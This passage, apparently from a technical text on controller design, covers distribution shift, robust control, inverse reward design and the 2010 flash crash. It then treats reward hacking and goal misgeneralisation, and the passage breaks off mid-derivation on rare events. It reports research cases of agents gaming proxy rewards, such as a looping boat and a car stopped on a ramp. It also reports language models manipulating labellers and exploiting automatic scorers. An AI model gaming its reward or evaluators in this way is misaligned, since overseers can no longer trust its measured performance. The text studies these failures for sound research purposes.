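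### What the four cases have in common

| | Insulin delivery | Plasma control | Cooling | Ground-collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Future glucose | Response of the plasma to the coils, learned in simulation | Response of temperatures to fans and water flow | Recovery path compared with terrain |
| Objective | Stay in a glucose range, with lows penalised more than highs | Match a target current, position and shape | Low energy cost within temperature limits | No harm, then no interference, then no collision |
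| Time between decisions | About 5 minutes | 0.1 milliseconds | Minutes | Continuous, with action in the last 1.5 seconds |
| Limits on situations | One patient at a time | One machine and planned discharges | One plant | Off for landings, refuelling and failed parts |
| Result | Time in range up from 61 to 69 percent in one trial | Several plasma shapes held on TCV | Savings of 9 to 21 percent in later tests | At least 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved |
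| Fallback | Preset pump rate | End the discharge | Ordinary set points | Leave the pilot in control |
| Weakest point | Model of the body | Fallback | Measuring the savings | Feedback from real use |

These cases meet most of the conditions in the earlier checklist for designers, and they also have practical advantages. Engineers can measure most of the outcomes that matter, such as glucose or temperature, and can predict the effects of an action from well-tested physics or plenty of data. New readings arrive soon enough to correct a mistake. The machine can take only a few actions, and if it stops, the result is usually bearable. Each case at least partly lacks one of these advantages.

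Insulin delivery lacks a good model because no equation can predict when a patient will eat or how their body will respond on a particular day. Frequent readings and a cautious cost function make up for some of this uncertainty, but not for a large unannounced meal.

Plasma control has no easy fallback. If the controller stops while the plasma is at full current, the plasma can hit the wall within milliseconds, which can seriously damage a large machine. Researchers can still try new controllers on a small experimental tokamak, where losing a discharge is acceptable.

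A cooling system's energy use is easy to measure, but the saving from a new controller depends on an estimate of what the old one would have used in the same weather. An engineer may therefore keep a poor controller because mild weather lowered energy use while it was running.

Auto GCAS gets new readings throughout a pull-up, but its designers get very little feedback from real emergencies. Lockheed Martin counts only 12 saves since 2014, while a cooling program with five-minute steps makes more than 100,000 decisions a year. The designers therefore had to rely on flight tests, simulations and pilots' opinions to check whether they had set the limits correctly.

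## When operating conditions differ from those assumed

The designers of Auto GCAS could test it only in conditions that they thought to fly or simulate. Engineers speak of distribution shift when a controller meets conditions that differ from the ones its designers prepared it for. A car's emergency brake can meet at least four kinds:

- States occur more or less often. A school opens beside the road, and children step out in front of the car more often than before.
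- The world responds differently to actions. On ice, the same pressure on the brakes takes much longer to stop the car.
- The sensors report something different. A garage replaces the windscreen, and the camera behind it now points slightly to the left.
- The quantities in the reward function mean something different. The designers measured passengers' discomfort by how sharply the car slows, but in a minibus with people standing, the same deceleration can break bones.

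In the first three cases the costs are still right, and the brake acts wrongly because its predictions are wrong. In the minibus case the cost formula understates the harm, even if the predictions are perfect.

A change in the weather is a shift only if it takes a system outside the conditions its designers assumed. A thermostat designed to handle cold can run through every winter without a shift.

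### Changing one thing at a time

In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) list five things that can change for a program that learns from rewards: the situations it starts in, its observations, the effects of its actions, the rewards it receives and how its policy runs on hardware. Engineers change the last of these when, for example, they move a trained network to a cheaper chip that rounds its numbers. Each of the five can change between training and use, during use, or both.

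They tried all five on three standard learning algorithms (DQN, A2C and PPO). Each program had to reach a target on a 30-by-30 grid with ten obstacles. After 250 attempts, the researchers changed one thing and let the program keep learning for another 150. The table gives average success rates for the last 50 attempts before the change and for all 150 after it.

| | DQN | A2C | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
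| Before any change | 96% | 81% | 73% |
| Program starts from another side of the grid | 55% | 72% | 59% |
| Obstacles begin to move | 80% | 59% | 46% |
| Program's view shifts by one cell | 44% | 56% | 76% |
| Rewards change | 75% | 63% | 68% |
| Hardware rounds the program's numbers | 87% | 82% | 81% |

Of the changes, DQN handled moving obstacles best, but they lowered PPO's performance the most. A shifted view lowered DQN's performance sharply and PPO's hardly at all. PPO was still improving when the changes came, so its rise to 76 percent doesn't mean that the shifted view helped. Each experiment had only five runs, and results varied a lot between runs.

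Published tests of programs that stop learning after training show a similar pattern. Wibowo and colleagues cite one in which PPO controlled a simulated running robot and scored 5,751 in normal conditions. Adding noise to the robot's readings cut the score to 901, a loss of 84 percent. Adding noise with the same standard deviation to its actions cut the score to 3,790, a loss of 34 percent, although the same amount of noise isn't necessarily as severe a disturbance in actions as in readings. In another test, a program for a robot hand succeeded about 86 percent of the time in training, 60 percent after large colour changes and 16 percent after large changes to the camera's position. A second program succeeded about 89 percent of the time in training, 32 percent after the colour changes and 51 percent after the camera changes. Which program looks better therefore depends on which change is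 tested.

Two changes can also hide each other. Suppose a robot starts on the left of a room 70 percent of the time and its camera shows the correct side. Later it starts on the left only 30 percent of the time, but the camera now also mirrors the image. The images still show "left" 70 percent of the time. An engineer who checks only how often each image occurs will find nothing wrong until the robot moves and the image moves the opposite way.

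### Right costs and a wrong base rate

A change in frequency alone can reverse the right action. Suppose a bank considers refusing an honest customer exactly as bad as approving a thief, so it refuses payments with more than a 50 percent chance of fraud. One payment shows a pattern that is 50 times as common among fraudulent payments as among legitimate ones, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio of 50. The software then multiplies its previous odds of fraud by 50.

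If 1 percent of payments are fraudulent, the odds of fraud start at 1 to 99 and become 50 to 99, which is a probability of 34 percent, so the bank approves the payment. Then thieves steal a large batch of card numbers, and fraud rises to 10 percent of payments. The odds now start at 1 to 9 and become 50 to 9, or 85 percent, so the bank should refuse. If its software still assumes that 1 percent of payments are fraudulent, it calculates 34 percent and the bank approves. If each mistake costs $10, approving loses about $8.50 on average, while refusing would lose about $1.50.

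The bank's costs were correct throughout, and it read the pattern correctly, so a more careful payoff table would not have prevented the mistake.

At the old base rate, the bank needed a likelihood ratio above 99 to justify refusing a payment. At the new one, it needs a ratio above only 9, so it wrongly approves every payment with a ratio between 9 and 99. The bank from the first section, which refuses payments when the probability of fraud is above 5.7 percent, would have refused this payment at either base rate. But it also makes mistakes when the evidence is weaker, because it still approves payments with ratios between about 0.5 and 6 that it should now refuse.

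Once the bank knows the new base rate, it can correct its scores with Elkan's theorem, which here means multiplying the odds by 11. Or it can leave the scores alone and refuse everything scored above 8.3 percent. But if the new thieves also behave differently, the ratio of 50 is out of date too.

### When the model of the world is slightly wrong

A controller's model of what its actions do can also be wrong, even when its assumed frequencies are accurate. The optimal controller from the separation principle, called the linear-quadratic-Gaussian (LQG) controller, has the lowest average penalty only if its model is exact. Certainty equivalence accounts for noise in the readings but not for errors in the model.

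Engineers therefore also want a stability margin, which is the amount by which the real system can differ from the model before the controller makes errors grow instead of shrink. By 1977 they had shown that a controller that observes the whole state without noise stays stable when its actions have anything more than half the assumed effect. Doyle (1978) showed in *Guaranteed margins for LQG regulators* that no margin is guaranteed when a Kalman filter has to estimate the state.

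The proof is a single example with two state variables. The controller reads one of them, with noise, and pushes on the other. Let q be the cost of errors relative to the cost of effort, and σ the strength of the random disturbances. The best controller multiplies its estimate by f = 2 + √(4 + q), and the best filter multiplies the unexpected part of each reading by d = 2 + √(4 + σ). Now suppose each action really has m times the effect in the model. The system becomes unstable once m reaches

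1 + 1/(fd)

If q and σ are both 60, then f and d are both 10, and an actuator only 1 percent stronger than the designers assumed is enough to make errors grow without limit. If q and σ are both 9,600, an actuator 0.01 percent stronger is enough. Since f and d can't fall below 4, no choice of costs gives this system a margin above 6.25 percent.

The filter is the weak point because it uses the model to predict what each action will do. When the prediction is wrong, the estimate is wrong too, and the controller then corrects a nonexistent error or misses a real one. Large values of f and d amplify this problem. A designer who raises the penalty on errors to make a controller more accurate can therefore make it more fragile, although Doyle remarks that many engineers had thought such changes would make it less sensitive. Plenty of LQG controllers have good margins, but the example shows that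 designers can't assume this and have to test each controller.

Robust control developed around this problem. Designers specify a family of models instead of one, and look for a controller that works acceptably for all of them. Suppose an error grows by a fifth at each step if the controller does nothing, and the designer assumes that each unit of correction removes one unit of error. The ideal controller for this model corrects by 1.2 times the present error, which leaves no error at the next step. But if each unit of correction removes two units, the error swings from 1 to −1.2, then to 1.44, and keeps growing in size.

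A robust designer might allow for a correction having anywhere from half to double its expected effect. The best fixed correction is then 0.96 times the error. In the worst case, 72 percent of the error remains after each step, so the error still shrinks toward zero. This robustness makes control less accurate on ordinary days, when the model is right, because 24 percent of the error remains after each step, whereas the ideal controller would leave none.

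A controller designed for a wider range of models gives up more performance, and if the range is too wide, no fixed correction works. This happens if an error grows by 20% each step when left alone and a correction could have anywhere from a tenth to double its expected effect. At the low end, the controller would have to correct by more than twice the error to shrink it, but at the high end, any correction above 1.1 times the error would make it grow. Somebody has to judge which models are plausible enough to include, and the guarantee covers only those. The researchers who trained the network for the Lausanne tokamak made a similar choice when they decided which quantities to vary in the simulator and by how much.

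### A written reward as evidence

Robust control treats the model of the system as uncertain but keeps the cost function fixed. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the reward function as uncertain. In its example, an engineer, Alice, writes a reward function for a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on land with only grass and dirt. Later the robot encounters lava, which Alice never considered. The terrain classifier produces a meaningless output, the reward function assigns that output an arbitrary value, and the robot may drive into the lava.

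Alice's formula hasn't changed. Its number measured what she wanted on grass and dirt, but it measures nothing on lava. In the grid experiment, by contrast, the reward itself changed, and the program could learn from the new numbers it received.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose that the robot should treat the written reward only as evidence of what the designer wanted. They assume that a designer is likely to write a particular reward if it leads to good behaviour in the place where she expects to use it:

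P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(βV)

V is the true value of the behaviour that the written reward produces in the training environment, and β is larger for a more skilled designer. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible true reward. Suppose two candidates agree about grass and dirt, but one makes lava terrible and the other ignores it. If the training environment has no lava, V is the same for both, so the written reward is no evidence for one over the other, even though Alice wrote the one that ignores lava.

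The planner in the paper chooses the robot's route by comparing the worst cases under the candidate reward functions. Suppose each step has a reward of −1, the direct route takes five steps and crosses one patch of lava, and the detour takes nine steps and avoids it. The candidates give lava an extra value of −10, 0 or +10 with equal probability. The worst cases are −15 for the direct route and −9 for the detour, so the planner takes the detour. Averaging over the candidates would not be enough to keep the robot out of the lava, because it amounts to using a single average reward function, under which the direct route is worth −5 and the detour −9.

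Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this on simulated maps. The training maps were 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, while lava covered 5 percent of each test map. When the robot had a separate indicator for lava, the cautious planner reliably avoided it, but a planner that optimized the written reward as given did not. In another test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training, but on the new terrain one reported a target and the other reported grass. The cautious planner mostly went to places where both sensors reported a target.

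In a harder version, the robot had no indicator for lava, only 50 raw measurements of each patch of ground. The cautious planner still did about as well when Alice's reward was a simple function of those measurements. Both the cautious and the literal planner did worse when a classifier first sorted each patch into dirt, grass or target. The literal planner did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to mistake at least one patch of lava for a target. The cautious planner did worse because it had to find simple functions of the raw measurements that matched behaviour based on the classifier's labels, and estimate how uncertain to be about those functions. Both tasks are harder when the labels aren't a simple function of the measurements.

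The method depends awkwardly on the default action, because a worst case has to be measured relative to something. If the designers give staying put a value of zero under every candidate reward function, the robot will stay put whenever the candidates disagree strongly. In a preliminary comparison, measuring against the average route in training worked best, though the researchers suspected this was because the test maps looked so much like the training maps. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) also describes comparing each state with baseline features as one of several ways to make the policy cautious, so the choice remained open six years later.

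Caution also lowers the reward when unknown terrain turns out to be valuable. If the unknown patch had been gold worth 10, the direct route would have earned 5, while the detour would still have earned −9. The tests used small maps and rewards that were weighted sums of features. In a rich environment, where almost everything is new in some respect, a planner this cautious might hardly move. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that the robot would eventually have to ask the designer. That is reasonable for a box-carrying robot, but an emergency brake must act before a designer could answer.

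### Carrying the intent to new objects

In *GIFT*, Amin, Dennler and Bobu (2026) try to make a reward function useful in new conditions instead of avoiding those conditions. Their robots learn rewards from demonstrations. For example, when a person packs a paintbrush for an art class, the robot may learn "pack paintbrushes" when the person meant "pack art supplies". If modelling clay is on the table before the next trip, the learned reward gives it an arbitrary value.

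GIFT gives a language model descriptions of what the person did and of some movements the person didn't choose. The model writes a sentence about the intent behind the difference. When new objects appear, it judges which of them serve that intent and matches each one to an object from training. The clay is then treated as a paintbrush, and everything irrelevant as a distractor. The robot applies its old reward function, unchanged, to this translated scene.

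Matching objects by appearance or name works less well, because a dish scrubber looks like a paintbrush and a toothbrush has a similar name. Amin and colleagues compared the methods on four simulated tasks with more than 50 objects. They measured how often each learned reward picked the movement a person would prefer. GIFT improved on the next best method by 20 percent in packing a backpack and filling a drawer, and by 7 percent in two simpler tasks. The same language model did worse without a stated intent, so part of the gain came from stating it. A real robot arm also favoured the right objects in two of the tasks.

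The tests used GPT-4o, a language model from 2024. A newer one might infer intents better, but the main weakness would remain. Amin and colleagues acknowledge that the language model can infer an intent that is too narrow or too broad, and that GIFT doesn't hold back under uncertainty. GIFT also can't assign a new reward to a new object. Lava matches neither grass nor dirt, so GIFT could make the dangerous mistake of treating it as a distractor. Inverse reward design would avoid both the lava and the modelling clay.

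GIFT is also slow. In the experiments, the researchers ran each matching step ten times and took the most common answer. This is fast enough for a robot packing a bag, but too slow for a controller that sends commands every tenth of a millisecond.

### A right reward and a wrong goal

A trained controller can fail in new conditions even when its reward function is right everywhere. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a program on CoinRun, a video game in which the player earns a reward for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the program often ran past it to the right-hand end, avoiding the obstacles on the way. Training had produced a policy that headed for the end of the level, even though the reward depended only on the coin.

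Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The program remains skilful but uses its skill for the wrong thing, whereas a robot hand that drops everything after a change of colour is just incompetent. One way to distinguish goal misgeneralisation from the lava problem is to compute the reward for a recorded bad run. In CoinRun the total is low, so the reward function was right and the policy was wrong. Alice's formula may give the drive through lava a high score, in which case the formula is at fault.

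These failures therefore need different repairs. The CoinRun program's reward is already correct, so rewriting it or treating it as uncertain doesn't help. The program needs training levels in which the coin is somewhere other than the right-hand end, and someone has to think of including them.

Many of the controllers in earlier sections can't fail in this way. An insulin program that uses model predictive control computes each dose afresh from its cost function, and a collision avoidance table comes directly from its costs. They can have bad models or bad costs, but they have no separately trained policy that could have learned a different goal. The tokamak network is a learned policy, so its designers have to consider this kind of failure.

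### A controller that changed its own conditions

A controller's own actions can also change the conditions it was designed for, as happened on 6 May 2010 with a program for selling financial contracts.

An investment firm wanted to protect its shares against a fall in prices by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, whose value follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. In the statement *Crash Cart*, Chilton (2010), a member of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), puts the value of the contracts at more than $4 billion. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the firm could have had a person manage the sale but chose a program. The program offered contracts at a rate of 9 percent of the trading volume in the previous minute, regardless of price or time.

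In ordinary conditions this is a sensible rule. High volume usually means many buyers, so a large sale will move the price less. But that afternoon the market was already down more than 4 percent, and buyers were scarce. The first buyers were mostly high-frequency traders, firms whose computers trade within fractions of a second and rarely hold anything for long. They soon began reselling the contracts to each other. *Flash Crash report released* (2010), which reproduces the summary of the official investigation, describes 14 seconds in which they traded more than 27,000 contracts and ended up with only about 200 more than before.

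The program responded to this volume by selling faster. It would have done the same if thousands of new investors had arrived, because it measured demand only by the number of trades. Its own sales also added to that number. If each contract it sold had led to more than about eleven trades in the next minute, 9 percent of those trades would have amounted to more than one contract, and the program could have kept accelerating in response to its own sales alone.

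The E-mini fell more than 5 percent in four and a half minutes, according to the investigation as quoted by Mother Jones (2010). By 2:45 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts. The fall spread to ordinary shares, and CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones index dropped nearly 1,000 points, briefly erasing $1 trillion in value. *May 6, 2010 Market Event Findings*, the staff report by the CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), describes an index-wide plunge of 5 to 6 percent within minutes and a recovery almost as fast.

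The program was not the only cause. Chilton wrote that there was "no one culprit", citing bad economic news from Europe and a market that was already short of buyers. The same rule might have caused no trouble on a calm day, so testing it on calm days would have revealed very little.

At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. The pause left people little time to think, but it broke the loop in which selling raised volume and higher volume triggered more selling.

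The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists an advisory committee's recommendations to regulators from February 2011. By then US exchanges had already begun pausing trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10 percent within five minutes. In 2013 they started to replace those pauses with a system called limit up-limit down, which prevents trades outside a band around the recent average price, normally 5 percent either way for the largest companies. It pauses trading if the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds. Another new rule halts the whole market after a 7 percent fall in the S&P 500. The old rule required a 10 percent fall in the Dow, and on 6 May the Dow fell slightly less than that.

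These rules limit price movements whatever their cause, so regulators don't have to foresee every bad selling program. But the rules don't correct the programs. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, the program that sold on 6 May continued after the five-second pause and was still selling at 2:51, while prices were rising.

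## What the written objective leaves out

The program that sold E-mini contracts in May 2010 followed a simple rule based on trading volume, a poor proxy for demand. A controller that searches for the highest reward can be more dangerous, because the search leads it towards states where the proxy is too high.

### How a harmless gap becomes a harmful one

Suppose an office has one temperature sensor, next to an air vent. The cooling controller's reward function gives points for low energy use and a comfortable sensor reading. If only that vent is open for an hour, the sensor reads a comfortable 22 degrees while everybody across the room is sweating, and the reward function scores that hour 50 points too high.

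Under the old controller this happens in one hour out of 1,000. The average overstatement is 0.05 points an hour, and an engineer who compares the rewards with staff complaints will find a good match. Then the company installs a controller that maximises the reward. Cooling one corner is cheap and scores well, so the new controller does it half the time, and the average overstatement rises to 25 points an hour. The error grew because the new policy reaches this state far more often, even though the formula and the building are the same.

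More records from the old controller wouldn't have helped much, since a full year of them would contain only about nine such hours.

Researchers call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score on the written reward by exploiting a gap between it and what the designers want. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a well-known 2016 case from the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Researchers wanted a program to complete laps as quickly as possible, and they rewarded it for hitting targets along the way. The program learned to drive the boat in circles and hit the same targets repeatedly, without completing the lap.

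In a made-up example, a lap might pass 20 targets in 60 seconds, or one every three seconds, while a tight circle passes three targets in six seconds, or one every two seconds. Circling then earns 50% more per second than racing. Someone trying to win the race has no reason to circle, so in any record of ordinary play, the score would look like a good measure of racing.

Unlike the CoinRun program that ran past the coin, the circling boat got a high reward, so here the reward function has to change.

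Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare reward functions with incomplete contracts, and call an AI misaligned whenever its reward function differs from the true welfare of the people concerned. Nearly every controller is misaligned by that standard, including thermostats that work well, so it is more useful to know when the difference between reward and welfare does serious harm.

### When an omission has no limit to its cost

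*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyzes a simple model in which a robot's proxy objective includes only some of the L attributes that people value. More of each attribute is better, but resources are limited, so raising one uses resources and lowering one frees them. The robot keeps changing the world to raise the proxy, which either reaches its maximum or, if it has none, increases without limit.

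Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The true value is A + B + C + D, and the limit on resources is

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

The designers can measure revenue easily and quality with some effort, so the proxy is A + B. Suppose the system starts with little revenue and quality but plenty of diversity and well-being:

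| | A and B, each | C and D, each | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first, the true value rises with the proxy, by a quarter. After that, every gain in the proxy lowers the true value, which ends below where it started. A designer who checked only the first half of the run would have approved the proxy.

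The loss stops at 14.1 because cutting diversity below zero would free no more resources under this formula. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem covers worlds where cutting an attribute always frees more resources, and in those worlds the loss has no upper limit.

The main step of the proof starts with any level of true value, u, however low. Among the possible states at least as good as u, one has the highest proxy score. Lowering an unmentioned attribute slightly in that state and spending the freed resources on a mentioned one gives another possible state with a higher proxy score. Any state that scores higher than the first must be worse than u, because the first had the highest score of all possible states at least as good as u. A robot that maximizes the proxy will therefore end up in a state worse than u. Since u can be any level, the loss has no limit.

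The argument needs two conditions:

- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Without this, there may be no highest score among the acceptable states. Diminishing returns on every attribute are enough, given some technical assumptions.
- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough to do the damage.

Under these conditions, the result holds regardless of which attributes the designers mention or how the robot searches, as long as the designers omit at least one attribute. It doesn't establish how long the harm takes to occur.

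#### Holding things still or changing the proxy

One remedy is to make the robot leave unchanged every attribute that the proxy doesn't mention. A suitably written proxy then rises only when the true value rises. But the robot would have to protect things nobody has listed, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain difficult.

The other remedy is for a person to revise the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help if the robot might destroy a large amount of an unmentioned attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy, because switching the robot off immediately then gives the best guaranteed outcome. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also assume that the robot is efficient, meaning it sacrifices unmentioned attributes only as far as doing so raises the proxy.

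The person should then mention whichever attributes currently add the most value per unit of resources. At the start of the example, one unit of resources adds about half a unit of revenue but only a fourteenth of a unit of diversity, so A + B is the right proxy. When all four attributes reach 5, a unit of resources adds a tenth of a unit to any of them, and the person should stop or switch. This works if the robot changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks. If the person combines both remedies and chooses the attributes again at each check, the robot reaches the best possible state, which has a value of 20 in this example.

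The theorem assumes that the controller optimises completely, which a real controller may not do. An insulin pump has a maximum dose and a cooling fan has a top speed, so neither can trade one thing for another indefinitely. What the designers left out may also have a natural minimum that people can tolerate. The NeurIPS summary of the reviews of *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) lists the applicability of the results to current real-world settings among the reviewers' concerns. The theorem is best read as a warning about long and powerful optimisation of a fixed proxy, and it doesn't predict what a particular pump will do.

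### Sudden drops in simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested how the optimiser's strength affects the results. They trained agents in four simulated settings: road traffic, restrictions during a COVID epidemic, insulin dosing, and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained each agent on one of nine deliberately flawed proxy rewards and scored it on the reward they actually wanted. They varied the number of parameters in the agents' networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

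They divided the flaws into three kinds. Counting up their results by kind gives this table:

| Kind of flaw | Meaning | Proxies tested | True reward fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misweighting | Right aims, wrong relative importance | 4 | 1 |
| Ontological | A different quantity stands for the same aim | 4 | 3 |
| Scope | The proxy covers only some places or times | 1 | 1 |

Proxy rewards with the wrong weights did less harm than those that used the wrong quantities or left some out, although nine proxies are too few to establish a rule. In four of the five harmful cases, the true reward dropped suddenly once the network reached a certain size.

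One of the sudden drops happened where cars join a highway. The researchers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks merged their car into the traffic, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks stopped their car on the ramp and left it there. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one wants to join. If it merges and everyone drives at 22 metres per second, the average speed is 22. If it stops and the others drive at 25, the average is 23.8, so the proxy gives a higher reward even though the stopped car never finishes its commute.

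In the epidemic setting, the proxy counted health and the economy but left out political cost. The larger network imposed restrictions before there were clear signs of infection, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as a failure because the true reward penalizes political cost, but the researchers had to choose that formula too, and some people would call the policy good.

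The insulin agent minimised a medical measure of risk that did not include the cost of its treatment. Its true reward also fell, but its behaviour did not change suddenly.

The precision of the agent's actions and the length of training also mattered, along with network size. When the researchers rounded the traffic agent's accelerations more finely, its proxy reward stayed about the same but its true reward fell. In Riverraid, where a proxy gave too little weight to smooth movement, larger networks did not lower the true reward, but with longer training it rose at first and then declined.

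In most cases the proxy and the true reward were strongly correlated, even where reward hacking occurred, so a high correlation is weak evidence that a proxy is safe to maximise. The sudden drops also make it unreliable to extrapolate from tests on a series of increasingly capable agents, because the trend can look fine until the drop occurs.

These were small networks that learned one task each. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) collect 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, 16 of them newly documented. They argue that foundation models, which learn from internet-scale data before further training on particular skills, haven't removed the problem and can make it worse. For example, language models can manipulate labelling systems to make their own performance look better. An AI agent's measured ability on a fixed automatic scorer can depend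 on whether the evaluator counts runs that exploited the scorer as successes. The collection can't show how common such behaviour is, because the cases were chosen for being surprising.

### Rewarding a step towards the goal

The boat's targets were meant as steps towards finishing the lap. Designers often reward such steps because a program learns faster when its first reward comes before the end. In the notation from the first section, u is the payoff of a single step and V counts everything that follows. Rewarding a useful but unpleasant step for its own sake puts some of V into u, so the computation counts that part twice.

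Marklund and colleagues prove that even a little of this can be disastrous. Their example has three states: an ordinary state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward. The controller has to pass through the means to reach the goal, but it can stay at the means indefinitely. After reaching the goal, it returns to the ordinary state and typically spends a long time there.

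Suppose the goal is worth 100 and the wait averages 100 steps. A full cycle then takes about 102 steps and earns 99, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designers give the means a reward of 5 instead of its true −1, because it leads to something valuable. Under their reward, the full cycle earns 105, or 1.03 per step, but staying at the means earns 5 per step. The controller therefore stays there forever, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible average.

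A reward of 5 is more than the mistake requires, since anything above about 0.99 would do. To define a slight mistake, Marklund and colleagues write the faulty reward as a mixture:

(1 − β) × true reward + β × value

Here, a state's value means how much better it is than average to be in that state, counting what follows. Adding a constant or multiplying by a positive number does not change the best policy. In the example, the means has a value about 97 higher than the ordinary state, so a β of 0.03 raises its reward from −1 to about 1.9, which is enough to trap the controller. Under the theorem, any β above zero traps the controller if the goal's reward is large enough and the wait is long enough.

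Two features of the environment make this possible:

- Some states have a high reward, but the controller can't visit them often.
- Other states have a high value and are easy to visit often, but their own reward is well below average.

The theorem covers only the three-state example. Marklund and colleagues expect the problem to arise in more complex environments with these features, but leave a general proof for later. They also say their definition of the mixture is probably too strict for real settings.

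A program can also mistake a means for the goal when it learns its reward function from people's choices. Someone who chooses vegetables over ice cream may dislike vegetables but care about health. A common method of learning rewards assumes that people choose only by the rewards they see, so it can treat the vegetables as the goal. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a program with a learned reward climbed to the top of a ladder on the way to a key and stayed there.

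Designers can reward progress without encouraging an agent to go in circles. In 1999, Andrew Ng and colleagues published a way to add such rewards without changing which policy is best. Roughly speaking, the designer adds reward for moving towards the goal and subtracts the same amount for moving away, so a boat or bicycle that goes round in a circle gains nothing.

### Discounting doubtful rewards

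Inverse reward design made a robot cautious by considering several possible true rewards. Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, tries a simpler kind of caution. The program keeps five estimates of each action's value, and three simulated annotators rate the rewards. With the settings Singha used, the program scores an action as

average estimated value / (1 + m + h)

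where m is the standard deviation of the five estimates and h that of the annotators' ratings. An action with an estimated value of 8, m = 1 and h = 2 scores only 2. A less attractive action with a value of 5 but little disagreement, say m + h = 0.25, scores 4, and the program prefers it.

Singha tested this on grids where the goal gave a reward of 10 and traps gave 4, although the traps worked against the true objective. On the largest grid, an ordinary learning program (DQN) visited traps about 4,290 times in the last 100 attempts. The cautious program visited them 274 times, 93.6 percent fewer.

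Training the cautious program took two to three times as much computation, and it learned more slowly. Its average observed reward was 1.23, compared with about 166 for DQN. Much of that difference is intended, because DQN earned its reward in the traps. But on the smallest grid the cautious program's true return was −4.0, exactly what it would get by taking all 40 permitted steps, at −0.1 each, without reaching the goal. Its observed return there was 9.1, which suggests that it did reach the goal. These figures are hard to reconcile, so it isn't clear how much the added caution reduced the program's useful work.

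The test also favoured the method. Singha programmed one annotator to give much more erratic ratings in the traps than elsewhere, so disagreement showed where the traps were. Real annotators may all make the same mistake. Three employees of the bank could agree that refusing a legitimate payment costs $10 without any of them thinking of the family at the motel, and the method would then have nothing to discount.

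### Why many proxies work for years

Most thermostats and fraud filters never behave as strangely as the circling boat. Four of the nine proxy rewards that Pan and colleagues tested did no harm as the networks grew. In one version of Riverraid, the agent was rewarded for surviving and for shooting as little as possible, although the true reward was the game score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, which also raised the score. A few agents, however, exploited a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level.

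A weak optimiser may never find the gap between its proxy reward and the true objective, and a controller with few possible actions may be unable to exploit it. ACAS X, for example, can tell a pilot to climb, descend or level off, which leaves it few ways to exploit a flaw in its reward function. Pan and colleagues' results support this, since smaller networks and coarser actions often led to a higher true reward.

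People also revise proxies. The analysts who tuned ACAS X did so between rounds of simulation, before a badly chosen penalty could endanger anyone. This is close to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy, and they note that in practice people revise objectives constantly. A theorem that assumes a fixed proxy therefore has limited relevance to a team that regularly revises its own.

This is a good defence of many existing controllers, but it applies to the proxy only when used with its present optimiser and available actions. Ten years without trouble under a simple cooling program are little evidence of what a stronger program would do with the same reward function. A company that upgrades the optimiser should test the proxy again, using measurements that aren't part of the reward, such as complaints from the far side of the office.

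Revising the objective also depends on somebody noticing the harm in time. People in a hot office complain the same afternoon, but a university that selects students by their predicted grades may admit ten classes before it learns how this has affected its reputation.

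## Why rare events are hard to weigh and to test

Some harms are so rare that engineers may finish tuning a controller before the first one happens. Suppose a controller has a one-in-a-million chance of causing an accident in any hour, and an accident costs 10 million. Accidents add 10 to the expected cost of every hour. The chance of a million hours without an accident is 0.999999^1,000,000, or about 37 percent. If no accident happens in that time, engineers who estimate the cost of accidents from the record will put it at zero.

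There is also a 37 percent chance of exactly one accident, which gives the correct figure of 10, and a 26 percent chance of two or more, which gives 20 or higher. These estimates are right on average, but the engineers have only one record. A precaution that cost 5 an hour and prevented the accidents would be worth having, but engineers with a clean record would reject it.

### What a clean record can show

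A clean record does put a limit on the risk. If an event has probability p in each trial, the chance of n trials without one is (1 − p)^n. Setting this to 5 percent and taking logarithms gives

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

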